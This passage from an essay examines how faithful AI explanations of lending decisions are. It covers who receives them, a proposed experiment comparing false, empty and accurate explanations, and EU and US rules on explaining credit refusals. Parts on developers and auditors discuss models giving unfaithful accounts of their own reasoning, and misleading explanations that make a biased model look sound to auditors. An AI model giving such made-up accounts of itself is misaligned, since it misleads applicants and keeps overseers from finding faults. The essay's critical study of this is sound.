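Bortolotti defends some ill-grounded explanations as epistemically innocent, but this defence applies only when the person has no access to a better one. The shopper with the stockings had no way to discover what had influenced her choice. A lender can usually discover what influenced its model's decision by changing the postcode and running the model again. Even when the model is too large or the search too slow, the lender, unlike the shopper, can realise that it doesn't know and say so.

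The benefits of a made-up reason can also go to the wrong person. A director who makes up a reason for hiring Tim keeps her sense of competence, which may help her go on learning. If a lender makes up a reason, any such comfort goes to the lender, while the applicant spends a year acting on the false reason.

One part of the defence still holds. Bortolotti argued that a stated reason gives other people something to challenge. A developer can challenge a model's account of itself by changing the question, as researchers did with the vehicle dilemma. An unsupported explanation is harmless, and may be useful, if the person receiving it treats it as a guess to test.

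### Different receivers

The right standard therefore depends on who receives the explanation and what they can check. The applicant can check almost nothing and may act for months on the reason she is given, so the minimum standard of faithfulness should be strictest for her. She also needs an explanation she can use to improve her application or dispute the decision.

A clinician has the patient and other evidence to go on. An explanation should above all help her tell good advice from bad, so researchers should report her accuracy on good and bad advice separately. An explanation that reveals the AI's mistakes, as the pictures of fries did, may be more useful to her than one she likes better.

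A developer can tolerate many false explanations. If one in five leads the developer to a real fault and each takes an hour to test, the developer finds a fault every five hours on average, which may be an excellent use of time. A false explanation is more harmful when it makes a faulty model look sound, because it gives the developer no reason to test anything.

That danger is greatest for a safety auditor, who has to find what is wrong with a system that its makers want her to pass. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed how easily explanations can mislead someone in that position. According to Jin and colleagues, the participants were 47 law students, and the model was an unfair one that advised on bail. Buçinca and colleagues report that people trusted the model almost ten times more when they saw misleading explanations than when they saw truthful ones that revealed its bias. The figure compares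 false explanations with true ones, not with none. Even so, an auditor should not treat her own satisfaction as evidence. If she can't establish why the system does something, she can report that as a finding, which a plausible story would hide.

### An experiment that would separate the properties

No experiment described so far has measured satisfaction, faithfulness and decisions separately while comparing false explanations with none. It would not be hard to design one. The researchers could build a simple lending model themselves, so that they knew the true reason for every decision, and have it rely on postcode for some applicants and debt for others. All the participants, playing loan officers, would see the model's recommendations, some right and some wrong, on past loans whose outcomes the researchers knew. They would fall into five groups:

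- no explanation
- a statement that the reason is unknown
- an empty explanation, such as "does not meet our lending criteria"
- a false explanation, which names debt when the postcode decided the case or the reverse
- an accurate explanation

Before anyone took part, the researchers would score each explanation's faithfulness by changing the factor it named and seeing whether the model's decision changed. Participants would rate their satisfaction on the seven-statement scale before learning how well they had done, unlike those in the pension study. The researchers would count participants' correct decisions separately for right and wrong recommendations. Finally, participants would judge new applications without the model, which would show whether they had learned anything false.

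| Comparison | What a difference would mean |
|---|---|
| Empty and none | Having any reason at all has an effect |
| False and empty | The false content has an effect |
| False and none | A false explanation is better or worse than silence |
| False and "unknown" | It is better or worse than admitting ignorance |
| Accurate and false | The truth of the reason has an effect |

The false and accurate explanations would have to be equally plausible, or the experiment could not separate the effect of falsehood from that of familiarity. Reversing the reasons helps, because each of the two factors is then the true reason in some cases and the false one in others. The groups would also need to be much larger than most of those in earlier studies. If each person made one decision, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50%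 and 60% correct. They would need fewer people if each person made several decisions.

In a second version, participants would play refused applicants instead of loan officers. Each would have a small sum of real money and choose whether to pay off a debt, dispute the decision or try another lender. Their earnings would depend on what the model really did. This version would come much closer than anything available now to measuring r, the chance that acting on a false reason works. It would also show how many people given no reason would investigate, which the earlier calculation had to assume.

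### What the law requires

The invented case is much like a real one, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025. A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that result, the agency said that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false. Unlike the applicant in the invented case, CK could tell that something was wrong, because a very good score is an odd reason for a refusal.

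The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, entitles people in her position to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, however complex the system is. A mathematical formula or a description of every step is not enough, because it would not be concise and intelligible. An explanation therefore has to meet minimum standards of both faithfulness and clarity. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. A lender could work this out by changing one detail at a time.

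CK still needed a way to check whether the new explanation was true. An expert for the Austrian court had wanted the agency to give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not require this. If an agency objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The regulator or court can therefore test an explanation even when the applicant cannot.

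Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in certain important decisions, including those on credit. The right applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Under the Act as passed in 2024, it was to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, to which the right is tied.

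American law on credit is older and in some ways more exact. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the 1976 legislative history, according to which consumers should benefit from learning a specific reason, such as a recent change of job, "instead of being told only that they do not meet a particular creditor's standards". Congress was in effect rejecting empty explanations, and the regulation under that law also rules out nearly true ones. In the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, a lender that considers references only from banks must not write "insufficient credit references" if it means "insufficient bank references".

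Human decisions fall under the same rule. When a loan officer decides, the CFPB's commentary says the reasons given must relate to the factors the officer actually reviewed. If an application goes through both a scoring system and an officer, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. The commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The CFPB's 2022 circular, since withdrawn, said that lenders had to give applicants specific reasons even if their algorithms were too complex to explain.

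Other parts of the regulation are changing. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports an October lawsuit over the CFPB's removal or narrowing of three of the regulation's protections. One change the bureau proposed in November 2025 was to end liability for "disparate impact", where a lender's policy harms one racial group more than others without intent to discriminate. Without that protection, an applicant given an accurate reason would learn about her postcode but might have fewer grounds for complaint.

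Some states are adding their own rules. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 2027, banks in Colorado must say when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused applicants all the data the AI used, and let them correct mistakes in it. The state has since adopted rules that count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A refused applicant in Denver would find her postcode in the data, but she couldn't tell from the data alone which item led to the refusal.
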